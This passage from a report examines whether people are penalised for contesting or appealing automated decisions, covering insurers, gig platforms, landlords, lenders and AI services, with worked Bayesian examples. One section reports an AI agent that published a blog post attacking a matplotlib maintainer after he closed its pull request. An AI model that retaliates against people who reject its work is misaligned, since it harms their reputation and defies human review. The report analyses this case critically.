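The case is still far from a verdict. On 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the plaintiffs' demands for documents in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* says the order requires the insurer to hand over a broad range of material about its use of AI in claims. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave both sides more time to prepare their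 arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August about which defences UnitedHealth could raise.

The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's. The court could rule for the patients on these claims without deciding whether it was wrong to discipline case managers. The documents may be more informative than the verdict if they become public and include personnel records.

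### Nurses who need permission

The evidence of actual penalties is weaker for nurses. Some nurses in the National Nurses United survey needed permission to override AI, so they could not do so without a superior finding out, though this requirement is not itself a penalty. Melissa Beebe, the California nurse who followed a sepsis alert she thought was wrong, feared discipline, but her hospital disputed her account.

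A union's survey and one nurse's account of what she feared support the claim that some nurses hold back from overriding, but neither documents a hospital punishing someone for it. Such cases may exist without becoming public, since personnel files are confidential.

### Staff who decline to use AI

Some employers now penalise workers for not using AI. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025 that he had given the company's engineers a week to start using AI coding assistants, then called those who had not done so to a Saturday meeting. Some had a good explanation, such as having just returned from a trip, and he fired the rest.

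Other companies judge staff partly on their use of AI. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees in April 2025 that performance reviews would include questions about it. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that a Microsoft executive, Julia Liuson, had asked managers to consider AI use when assessing their teams. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture was counting how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools, and would consider their use of the tools when deciding promotions.

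Armstrong's account is unusually good evidence that a penalty took place, because he imposed it himself. It is less reliable on whether the engineers had good reasons, since they did not get to tell their side. The reports about Microsoft and Accenture describe policies of considering AI use, which do not prove that anybody lost a promotion over it.

An employer is entitled to decide which tools its staff use, and an engineer who never opens a program has not found any errors in it. But a count of log-ins cannot distinguish that engineer from one who tried the program for a month, found that it introduced bugs and went back to writing code by hand. Both will have few log-ins, while someone who asks the program trivial questions every morning will have many. The count also doesn't record people's reasons for not using the program. At Coinbase, Armstrong at least asked people for their reasons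 before firing them.

### Penalties for contesting and wider rules

A worker is penalised for contesting a decision if they end up worse off than someone who did not contest it but whose work was otherwise the same. At Deliveroo, a rider who went on strike lost the same number of points as one who overslept, so the rule also affected people who were not contesting anything. At Foodinho, a rider lost guaranteed bookings because of refused or cancelled orders. A rider who had accepted the same orders would have kept those bookings, so the penalty was for contesting.

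| Case | What the organisation recorded | Best evidence | Is the penalty for contesting itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveroo, booking score | Missed shifts and late cancellations | Court finding | No, it also affected riders who were ill or overslept |
| Foodinho, excellence score | Deliveries, busy hours, missed shifts, ratings | Court and regulator's findings | No, it affected anyone who worked less |
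| Foodinho, reassigned orders | Orders refused or cancelled | Regulator's finding, based on internal documents | Yes |
| Ola, fraud score | Estimated probability of fraud | Court finding that drivers had a right to information | Unknown |
| DoorDash, Platinum status | Share of offers accepted | Company's published terms | Yes, though other requirements also apply |
| naviHealth, length of stay | Difference between actual and predicted stays | Internal documents reported by journalists | Largely, but a stay can overrun for reasons beyond the case manager's control |
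| Hospitals, overrides by nurses | Requests for permission to override | Union survey and individual accounts | Feared, but not documented |
| Coinbase, AI coding tools | Engineers who had not started using them | Chief executive's own account | Yes |

Most of the well-documented penalties are for refusing. naviHealth is the only strong case of a penalty for overriding, and none of the cases shows a company punishing a worker for appealing. This may be partly because penalties for refusing are easier for outsiders to see. A platform has to tell couriers about their acceptance rates if it wants those rates to rise, but it gains nothing by announcing that it penalises them for appealing.

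It is also unclear how often any of this happens. In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and imposed 53,861 temporary blocks for reasons such as expired documents or cash that a rider had not yet paid in. The authority established that some disconnections followed refused or cancelled orders, but it did not publish how many, and the riders concerned may not have known why they were disconnected.

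## Are customers and account holders penalised for disputing decisions?

Until 2019, landlords in New York could lawfully reject an applicant for having once been in housing court. These rejections are the clearest evidence outside employment that people lose out because of past disputes. American mortgage rules also require extra checks on some borrowers who dispute a debt. Much less is known about whether online shops, platforms and AI services treat people worse for appealing, though some keep detailed records of the accounts they flag.

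### New York's tenant blacklist

Tenant screening bureaus collect names from court records and sell reports about applicants to landlords. According to the property site Brick Underground (2019), their "blacklist" was essentially a list of everyone who had been in a dispute in New York City's housing court, whatever the outcome. A tenant who had won her case could therefore look much the same to a landlord as one who owed a year's rent.

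Some people were on the list because a landlord had taken them to court, even though they had not contested anything. Others were there because they had stood up for themselves. Battaglia (2026) warns that tenants who withhold rent to force repairs can still end up on the blacklist. These tenants were challenging a landlord rather than software, but their records were likewise seen by strangers who knew almost nothing about the case.

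amNewYork's *New York tenants worry new blacklist ban won't be enforced* describes what this meant for Jane Burbank, a 69-year-old psychoanalyst. She was a day away from signing for an apartment when a background check showed that she had been in housing court a few years earlier, and the arrangement fell through. She told another broker that the legal description of her case was inaccurate. He seemed to understand, but indicated that the landlord would never rent to her. A landlord with several applicants has little reason to find out who was right, since it is easier to choose someone with no record.

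The state banned such refusals in June 2019. Under the law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Denial on the basis of involvement in prior disputes prohibited*, a landlord may not refuse to rent to people because they were involved in a past or pending landlord-tenant case. A tenant would struggle to prove what a landlord was thinking, so the law shifts the burden of proof:

1. Someone establishes that the landlord asked a screening bureau about the applicant or inspected court records about her.
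2. The landlord then refused to rent to her.
3. The law presumes that the landlord broke the ban, unless the landlord can show otherwise, for example with evidence that her income was too low.

This rule is strong on paper because it doesn't require evidence that the landlord admitted the reason for a refusal. But the New York State Bar Association's *What Is the Tenant Blacklist* notes that tenants cannot sue under it themselves and can only complain and hope that the authorities take up the case. The association also summarises the law as banning refusals based "solely" on the blacklist, a word that does not appear in the ban itself. If courts read it that way, a landlord who had a second reason for refusing a tenant could escape liability.

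The maximum fine is $1,000, according to Brick Underground. That may not deter many landlords. Suppose a landlord thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant with a court record will cost him four months' rent at $3,000 a month. He expects to lose $1,200 by accepting her, which is more than the maximum fine for rejecting her, even if he is sure to be caught. If the authorities catch one such landlord in ten, the expected fine is at most $100.

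Some landlords continued the practice. In August 2022 New York's attorney general took action against Clipper Equity, which had denied applications after obtaining the applicants' housing court records (New York Attorney General, *Attorney General James Cracks Down on Tenant Blacklisting*, 2022). The 2019 law also banned the courts' administrators from selling data about tenancies, evictions and rent, which cut off one source of the records.

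There seems to be no published study of whether refusals fell after the ban. Counting complaints would not show this, because few rejected applicants learn the real reason. One landlord had told Burbank that a more financially qualified applicant had come forward. This may have been true, but a landlord hiding a forbidden reason could say the same thing. Battaglia, writing seven years after the ban, still warns that landlords may look for another reason to reject people who have been in housing court. Researchers could test this by sending landlords pairs of applications that are identical except for an old court case and comparing the replies.

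### Disputed debts in mortgage applications

An American who finds someone else's unpaid bill on her credit file can dispute it. If she applies for a mortgage before the dispute is settled, the open dispute can prevent her from being approved automatically.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against losses on home loans. Lenders rate applications with its automated scorecard, TOTAL. In 2013, HUD explained that accounts marked as disputed do not count towards the credit score that TOTAL uses. The scorecard could therefore accept a borrower without considering her largest unpaid debt if she had disputed it, so the FHA requires the lender to consider that debt separately.

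The rule applies to "derogatory" accounts, meaning those with a bad payment history. When TOTAL accepts an application, the lender adds up the balances of the borrower's disputed derogatory accounts, excluding medical debts. If these balances come to $1,000 or more, HUD requires manual underwriting, in which a person assesses the application. A borrower who disputes two overdue bills of $600 and $500 would lose the automated approval, but she would keep it if the $500 bill were medical, because only $600 would count.

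This threshold seems to have lasted. UHM's *FHA Manual Underwriting Job Aid*, a lender's undated guide to the FHA's present handbook, lists disputed accounts totalling $1,000 or more among the common reasons for manual underwriting. Under the harsher version that HUD announced in 2012, borrowers with recent disputes above $1,000 would have had to pay the balance, or agree a payment plan and make at least three payments, unless they were victims of identity theft. Other borrowers who did not owe the money would still have had to start paying it to get an FHA loan.

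Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, says its underwriting software indicates whether the lender has to investigate a disputed account. If so, the lender must find out whether the account belongs to the borrower and whether the information about it is accurate and complete, which determines whether the debt should count at all.

Disputing a bad debt can raise a borrower's credit score, and National Mortgage Professional's *HUD Now Requires Many Credit Report Disputes Resolved* gives this as the reason for lenders' rules on disputes. Without such a rule, a borrower could get the scorecard to overlook all her bad debts by disputing them shortly before applying.

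But an honest borrower can still be worse off for disputing. Suppose two borrowers each have a $1,400 debt on their files that belongs to someone else, and both have good enough finances for TOTAL to accept them anyway. One ignores the error and keeps her automated approval. The other disputes it and has to go through manual underwriting. She may have to produce more documents and wait longer, and the seller may find another buyer. The extra check is therefore a mild penalty for disputing, even though nobody thinks worse of her for it.

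The manual check can also help borrowers, because an underwriter can read a letter proving that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, which a credit score cannot take into account. If the false debt would have made a borrower's score too low, the dispute and the human review may be the only way to get the loan. The FHA's rule also differs from rejecting someone for having disputed a debt, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts. HUD's letters do not show how many borrowers lose a loan or a house because of the delay.

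### Accounts closed after payment disputes

A customer who cannot get a refund from a shop can ask her bank for a chargeback, which reverses the card payment. The shop loses the money and usually pays a fee, so it has a commercial reason to get rid of customers who do this. A customer whose account with the same company also holds films, games or years of photographs can lose far more than the original payment if the company closes it.

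A shop can respond to a chargeback without penalising the customer. Suppose a customer pays $40 for a game that does not work, and her bank returns the money. If the shop removes the game from her account, both sides are back where they started. If it also locks her out of $600 worth of other games she has paid for, it has penalised her for disputing the payment.

Shops reply that some customers use chargebacks to get things for free, and that a shop should not have to keep serving them. This argument is stronger than the one for counting rejected appeals, because the bank, not the shop, decides the dispute. But it applies only to disputes that the customer loses. If the bank finds that the charge was wrong and the shop closes the account anyway, the shop is punishing the customer for a valid complaint. A bank may also rule for a customer simply because the shop never answered, so winning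 a dispute does not prove that the customer was right.

There are no reliable public figures on how often companies close accounts because a customer disputed a decision. Individual complaints are hard to assess, since the customer rarely knows everything the company considered and the company rarely replies in public. Some closures that look like punishment for a chargeback may be due to a stolen card or an unpaid debt. The refund scores that some retailers use could also take payment disputes into account, but their formulas are secret.

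### When appealing is a burden

Companies can make appealing difficult without penalising anyone for it. If a platform asks for a passport from everyone who appeals, some people will give up because they do not have one or do not want to send it. This burden becomes a penalty only if the platform treats people worse afterwards because they appealed.

An identity check for appeals can be hard to tell apart from a penalty for appealing. Suppose a platform requires a passport scan with each appeal, then keeps the scans and uses them to stop banned users from opening new accounts. A user who appeals and loses can never come back, while one who doesn't appeal can open a second account under another e-mail address. The platform may have collected the scans only to check who was appealing, but users who lose their appeals still end up worse off for having used the official procedure.

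OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, requires some users to verify their identity or age, whether or not they have appealed. OpenAI says customers in Italy have 60 days to complete the age check, after which it disables their accounts until they do. It asks users who appeal for account identifiers and any relevant context. If they noticed unauthorised payments, it also asks for details of the charges and the card, including the last four digits of the card number. These requests take some effort to answer, but they are not evidence that OpenAI penalises users for appealing.

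Repeated refusal can also wear people down. *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user's appeal against the loss of an account. In July 2026 the company replied that it was upholding its decision "to issue a warning" and would consider no more appeals in the case. The user was confused because the account had stopped working altogether. If the post is accurate, a reviewer may have misunderstood the appeal, and the user could not appeal again to correct the mistake.

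This is one person's account, and it does not show whether software or a human wrote the reply. A final answer in one case is also not a penalty for appealing, because it leaves the user no worse off than before the last appeal. Unlike a suspension under Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, it does not stop the user from appealing against a different decision later.

### Accounts flagged by AI services

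AI companies use software to look for people who ask their models for help with fraud, weapons or hacking. They ban some of these people, who can then appeal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes totals every six months. The figures below come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026), except for the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Reversal rate |
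|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The reversal rate more than tripled in a year. Anthropic may have wrongly banned more people in 2026, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The rate is approximate, because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period and others may still have been open at the end of June.

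There were only about 3.5% as many appeals as bans in 2026, so the 42,000 reversals could be a small part of the mistakes. If 1% of the roughly 11 million other bans were wrong, that would add 110,000 mistakes. But the true share could be much lower, because a person who opens hundreds of accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal against each ban.

Users banned by Anthropic have to log in to reach the appeal form, and the company warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Whether or not they appeal, they can delete their accounts while banned and can usually export at least some of their data.

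The records can outlast the ban. When a user deletes an ordinary conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a conversation as breaking the rules, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the software's score for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*.

Anthropic's retention rules do not set a separate period for appeals, although they allow the company to keep conversations to resolve disputes. They also do not specify whether the company deletes the score when a user wins an appeal. If a mistaken score stayed on file and counted towards a later ban, the user would be worse off than someone the software had never flagged. But this would penalise the user for the false flag rather than the appeal, since a user who did not appeal would have the same score.

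Pressing the thumbs-down button on a wrong answer from Anthropic's software is a small way of contesting it. Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years, but there is no sign that the company treats people who press the button any worse.

People who repeat a refused request may run a greater risk of being penalised than people who appeal. Suppose a nurse worried about a patient asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller would be fatal, and the chatbot refuses to answer. She rewords the question four times, adding more about her job each time. She is trying to correct the chatbot's mistake, but software that counts attempts may flag her for trying to get round a safety filter.

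OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to circumvent safety filters among the reasons for a warning. Further violations can lead to restrictions or a permanent ban, though users can appeal against the warning. Anthropic bans people for repeated violations. For customers who connect their own software to its models, it bases warnings on thresholds for the whole account, so a business could receive one because of what several of its users typed. Neither company explains whether rewording a harmless question counts as a new violation. If it does, the nurse could lose her account for rewording her question, even though it was harmless.

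Security researchers face this problem more often than most people, because testing a system for weaknesses can look like an attack. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit access to some of its models while it reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledges that the checks may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, but expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. It also says security teams can apply in advance for more permissive access. This helps those who already know they will need it, but not a programmer who first triggers the filter while fixing a bug.

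Logging alone does not show that a company penalises people, because it may keep a flag for seven years only to recognise a banned user who returns. Anthropic's totals cannot show whether appeals count against people, because they do not include the history of individual accounts.

### ChatGPT's notes about its users

In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a feature that builds a profile of the user from past conversations and inserts it at the start of each new chat. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to print his profile. It recorded 30 of his last 121 messages as having "good interaction quality" and nine as having "bad interaction quality".

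The profile did not define either term. A bad interaction could be one in which the user was rude, the answer was poor or the conversation was unproductive. If complaints about wrong answers made an interaction "bad", the count would partly reflect how often the user disputed answers. If the label described the model's performance, OpenAI could use it to find faults in the model, and it would not reflect on the user.

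Another line in Willison's ChatGPT profile is closer to a record of him disputing answers. It described a user who often cross-checks information and tends to ask for recalculations or alternative sources. But the line appeared under a heading about response preferences, and it probably made ChatGPT show more of its working.

Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, helps explain what such notes were for. The preferences section of Rehberger's profile began with an instruction to use the preferences "to improve response quality". The profile also recorded that Rehberger had often tested AI models for vulnerabilities. This accurately describes a security researcher's job, but it could look suspicious in a fraud team's files.

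Rehberger's test account had 17 entries about usage, including account age and screen size, but no ratings of interaction quality. OpenAI may have added the ratings later or only for some users. Rehberger warns that ChatGPT sometimes invents details when asked to print its instructions. The exact numbers in Willison's profile fit the rest of it well, which makes invention less likely but does not rule it out.

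Users can now correct ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers, ask it not to mention something again or turn memory off, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The summary may not include everything, and even with memory off, ChatGPT may make limited use of past context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. The guide does not mention interaction quality, so it is unclear whether the ratings still exist.

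Neither Willison nor Rehberger found that ChatGPT gave worse answers to people with bad ratings. Someone could test this by asking a model the same question 1,000 times with a profile showing 7% bad interactions and 1,000 times with one showing 70%. If the answers were equally good, the rating would be harmless in that setting, though OpenAI could still use it elsewhere.

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer, raise a similar question. They often ask for permission first, and a user who denies a request or interrupts the agent is overriding it, sometimes to prevent serious damage. Anthropic's retention rules cover sessions with its agent, Claude Code, on personal accounts, but do not mention denied or interrupted actions. A denial is part of the session, so the company probably stores it with the rest of it. There is no good public evidence that any provider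 counts denials against users, though an employer that tracks how much its staff use AI might have more reason to do so.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. The agent had submitted a change that was meant to make the library slightly faster, and Shambaugh had closed the request. The agent replied to him with a link to the post (Willison, 2026).

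The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". According to the extract 404 Media published, it said the code had been fine and that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". This was partly true, since the code was rejected under Matplotlib's requirement that a human be involved in new contributions. But Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than he would have needed to write the code himself. The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too fragile to be worth having, whoever wrote the code.

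It is less certain that the agent acted on its own. It was active on the software site GitHub day and night for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours in, according to data Shambaugh collected. This suggests that a program was doing the work, but its owner could still have told it what to write.

The owner later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The instructions the owner published described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included a direction not to stand down when it was right, but no direction to attack anyone. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, with a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, and they rely partly on the word of an unidentified owner.

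The attack was a penalty for refusing, whoever decided on it. Shambaugh had rejected the code under his own name on a public website, and the post used that decision to damage his reputation. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent, generally from people who had followed a link to its blog rather than to his own account or the full discussion. He knew how such agents worked and had time to write a reply the same day. A maintainer without that knowledge or time could have suffered much more.

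This case provides little evidence about how AI companies treat their customers. The owner ran the agent with OpenClaw, a tool for setting up autonomous agents, and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. Shambaugh also had no appeals team to contact. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online, and the owner kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down, and the agent's GitHub account then went quiet. He asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record of what had happened.

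## Does a record of appeals predict abuse?

A fraud team that treats appeals as a warning sign assumes that people who appeal are more likely to be abusive than people who don't. Even with the same software, whether this is true depends on which users choose to appeal and whom the team compares them with. Platforms publish how often appeals succeed, but they rarely publish the figures that would show whether people who appeal are more or less likely to be abusive.

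### A worked example

In a hypothetical marketplace, 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are fraudulent. The marketplace's software flags 800 of the fraudulent accounts and 990 (1%) of the 99,000 honest ones. Among flagged users, 20% of the fraudsters and 60% of the honest users appeal.

| | Flagged | Appealed | Did not appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| Honest accounts | 990 | 594 | 396 |
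| Share that are fraudulent | 45% | 21% | 62% |

Among flagged accounts, appealing is evidence of innocence. A flagged account has a 45% chance of being fraudulent, which falls to 21% if its owner appeals and rises to 62% if the owner does not.

The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

odds of fraud after an appeal = odds of fraud after the flag × (appeal rate of flagged fraudsters ÷ appeal rate of flagged honest users)

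The odds that a flagged user is a fraudster are 800 to 990, or 0.81. Multiplying by the ratio of the two groups' appeal rates, 0.20 ÷ 0.60, gives 0.27, or 27 fraudsters for every 100 honest users among those who appeal. Fraudsters therefore make up 21% of those who appeal. Only the ratio of the appeal rates affects this share, so if both groups appealed half as often, the marketplace would receive half as many appeals and 21% would still come from fraudsters.

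TSPA's observation that deliberate bad actors rarely appeal fits this case, but it comes from practitioners' experience, and TSPA gives no appeal rates.

### Comparing appellants with everyone

A model that compares appellants with all accounts will still learn to associate appeals with fraud, because 21% of appellants are fraudsters, compared with 1% of all account holders. Only 840 of the 99,246 people who never appealed are fraudsters, so appellants are about 25 times as likely to be fraudsters as people who didn't appeal.

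That figure is correct, but the suspicion came from the flag. Only flagged users in this marketplace have anything to appeal, so a record of an appeal is also a record of a flag. The model attributes the higher risk indicated by the flag to the appeal, which obscures the fact that, among flagged users, an appeal made fraud less likely.

Engineers can avoid the mistake by training the model on flagged accounts alone, or by including the flag as a separate input. Either way, the model can learn that a flag raises the risk and an appeal then lowers it. The mistake is harder to avoid when data moves between companies. A payments firm that receives the number of appeals a seller has made, but not the flags that prompted them, cannot separate the effect of an appeal from the effect of a flag.

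### When fraudsters appeal more often

If instead 90% of flagged fraudsters appeal and only 30% of flagged honest users do, the same software making the same mistakes leads to appeals from 720 fraudsters and 297 honest users. The formula now multiplies the odds of fraud by three rather than dividing them by three, and 71% of appellants are fraudulent, compared with 10% of flagged users who don't appeal.

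A record of appeals could predict abuse where fraudsters have more at stake than honest users. A gang with thousands of pounds frozen in its accounts has a strong reason to appeal against every flag, and can automate its appeals. An honest customer who bought one lamp three years ago may never appeal, because she may not notice that the marketplace has closed her account.

The design of the appeal form also affects the ratio. A longer form may stop scripts, but TSPA notes that users find it hard to write a successful argument and doubt anyone will act on it. If the form deters honest people more than fraudsters, the share of fraudsters among appellants rises.

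Meta is about to change its appeals process in the EU. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it difficult for users to explain why they disagreed with a decision or to supply evidence (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Meta denied breaking the law but has since offered commitments on reporting and complaints. The Commission made these binding in November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). If different people start to appeal once appealing is easier, any pattern that Meta or a researcher found in the old appeals may no longer hold.

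### What a lost appeal adds

Counting only failed appeals helps less than a fraud team might expect. If reviewers in the first case, where honest users appeal more often, clear 80% of the honest appellants and mistakenly clear 10% of the fraudsters, about 119 honest users and 144 fraudsters lose their appeals. Fraudsters then make up 55% of those who lose.

The rate for flagged users whose appeals failed is higher than the 45% for flagged accounts in general, but lower than the 62% for flagged users who never appealed. A team that penalised failed appeals and ignored users who never appealed would be targeting the less suspicious group.

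In the second case, with the same reviewers, 92% of the people who lose their appeals are fraudulent, so a lost appeal is strong evidence of fraud. A platform that does not know which case applies cannot tell whether a failed appeal deserves any weight beyond the original flag. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, says more flatly that "A rejected appeal or report does not establish bad faith."

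### How the signal can feed itself

Suppose the marketplace in the first case adds past appeals to its fraud model, and this raises an honest appellant's chance of a false flag over the next year from 1% to 5%. The 594 honest appellants will then get about 30 new false flags instead of 6.

If 60% of those 30 users appeal again, 18 honest people will have two flags and two appeals on file. A reviewer who opens one of these files will see what looks like a pattern, even though the first appeal helped cause the second flag.

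The new flags can also distort the next version of the model. Twelve of the 30 users do not appeal, and three or four of the rest lose their appeals. The marketplace will therefore store about 15 of these honest accounts as examples of fraud, compared with 3 if it had ignored the earlier appeals. Most of these examples have an appeal in their history, which will make appealing look even more suspicious. Refund scores that count requests for review carry the same risk.

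The marketplace may not notice the increase, because 24 extra false flags among 99,000 honest users raise the overall false-flag rate only from 1% to about 1.02%, even though the rate for honest people who have appealed is five times what it was. It would be much more likely to find the difference through a matched audit of people who won their appeals.

### Reversal rates in the EU

If reviewers are usually right, the reversal rate (the share of appealed decisions that they change) gives a rough idea of how many appellants had a good case. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through internal systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

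Maynard's figure for the second half of 2025 is higher. The very large platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed 39.1% of decisions (17.7 million of 45.3 million). Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report their outcomes. The table combines some of Maynard's figures with those of the independent Appeals Centre Europe.

| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Reversal rate |
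|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | July–December 2025 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | July–December 2025 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | July–December 2025 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | July–December 2025 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | July–December 2025 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | July–December 2025 | 9.6% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all content it could review | October 2025–September 2026 | About 75% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, removed content | April 2025–March 2026 | 52% |
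| Appeals Centre Europe, suspended accounts | April 2025–March 2026 | 35% |

The marketplaces' high reversal rates make it hard to treat an appeal there as a sign of abuse. SHEIN reversed more than nine in ten of the decisions it reconsidered, which means it judged them wrong or at least not worth defending. Google Shopping's rate is striking for a service that had suspended so many users for unfounded complaints earlier in the year.

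YouTube's 9.6% success rate for appeals could mean that many of the appeals are baseless, that YouTube makes few mistakes, or that its reviewers are reluctant to admit mistakes. A platform that grants a smaller share of appeals will leave more users with failed appeals on their record, whether or not those appeals had merit.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) says the centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned about three-quarters of the decisions where it could see the content. This figure, the centre's newest, needs the most care because many disputes come from people who reported someone else's post and want the platform to remove it. In more than 1,000 cases, the appellants had not been accused of anything and were challenging platforms' decisions to leave suspected scams online. EconoTimes' *EU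 Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre found violations in 86% of those cases.

The rates of 52% and 35% in the centre's previous report are more relevant to people whom a platform has penalised, though the 35% is based on fewer than 150 cases. The centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms seldom sent it the content. Meta sent it in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. If platforms tend to send content for the cases they are confident about, 35% is too low for suspended users as a whole.

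When a platform sends nothing, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. It did this in 72% of its decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Its reversal rate for that period was 59% excluding defaults and 88% including them. In Maynard's tally, 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, and default decisions may also explain much of that figure.

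The centre's data includes one direct test of whether people who appeal a lot tend to be wrong. Three organisations that monitor hate speech sent the centre over 1,000 disputes in which it could review the content. It sided with them in 68% of these, compared with 63% for all disputes about content left online. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed cases. These are expert organisations that choose their cases, so an ordinary user who appeals often may do worse. But a rule that treated volume alone as abuse would have flagged some of the most accurate complainants.

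### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In both versions of the worked example, the software flagged 1,790 accounts, 990 of them (55%) wrongly. If reviewers had made no mistakes, the reversal rate would have been 79% in the first version and 29% in the second. The rates differ because different people appealed.

Agarwal and colleagues explain that each reversal is a decision the platform has conceded was wrong, so the number of reversals is a minimum for the number of mistakes, however unrepresentative the appellants are. In the first version, 594 reversals would prove that at least 33% of the flags were wrong, and in the second, 297 would prove at least 17%. Both minimums are correct but well below 55%.

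In one of the paper's examples, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, which shows that the platform missed its target, even without a check of the removals that nobody appealed. This conclusion would fail only if more than 36.2% of the reversals were not real admissions of error.

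A reversal does not always mean that the platform made a mistake. A platform may restore a post as a gesture of goodwill, because its rules have changed, or because the user supplied new evidence. The method also requires the platform to match each reversal to a decision in the group it is measuring, rather than count all the reversals that arrive in the same six months.

A platform can report high accuracy and still reverse many of the decisions that users challenge. According to Trujillo and colleagues, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated moderation system's removals in the second half of 2025 were correct, which implies that 2.4% were wrong. Yet TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users complained about.

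The two are closer than they look, because few decisions lead to a complaint. TikTok reported taking about 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative under its terms and reversing about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The reversals equal 2.8% of the actions, slightly more than the 2.4% error rate implied by its precision figure. These percentages may well cover different decisions, since complaints can concern posts that TikTok left up or actions it took in an earlier period, and the precision figure covers only automated removals. If they covered the same decisions, they would contradict each other, because reversals cannot outnumber mistakes.

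### Health insurance denials

KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed data on Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance. In 2024 these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials. When they did appeal, the insurers fully or partly overturned the denial 80.7% of the time.

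Appeals overturned about 380,000 of the 4.1 million denials, or 9%. The four-in-five reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, and doctors may have appealed mainly when the case was strong. Nobody reviewed the 3.6 million unchallenged denials, so the share of all denials that were mistakes is unknown. It could even be below 9%, because insurers often approve treatment once a doctor sends a missing document, and the first refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had.

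Reversals were less common in the plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. According to KFF, customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials they reconsidered.

Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict, its program for predicting nursing-home stays, has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, about 0.18% of denials were shown to be wrong on appeal. The true share could be far higher, but it can't be inferred from the reversal rate.

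When patients appeal, insurers usually end up accepting their objections. None of this evidence suggests that these patients are dishonest, so an insurer would have little reason to penalise them as troublemakers.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. One of its methods spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had earned money in January and lost the job in February could appear to have concealed income in March.

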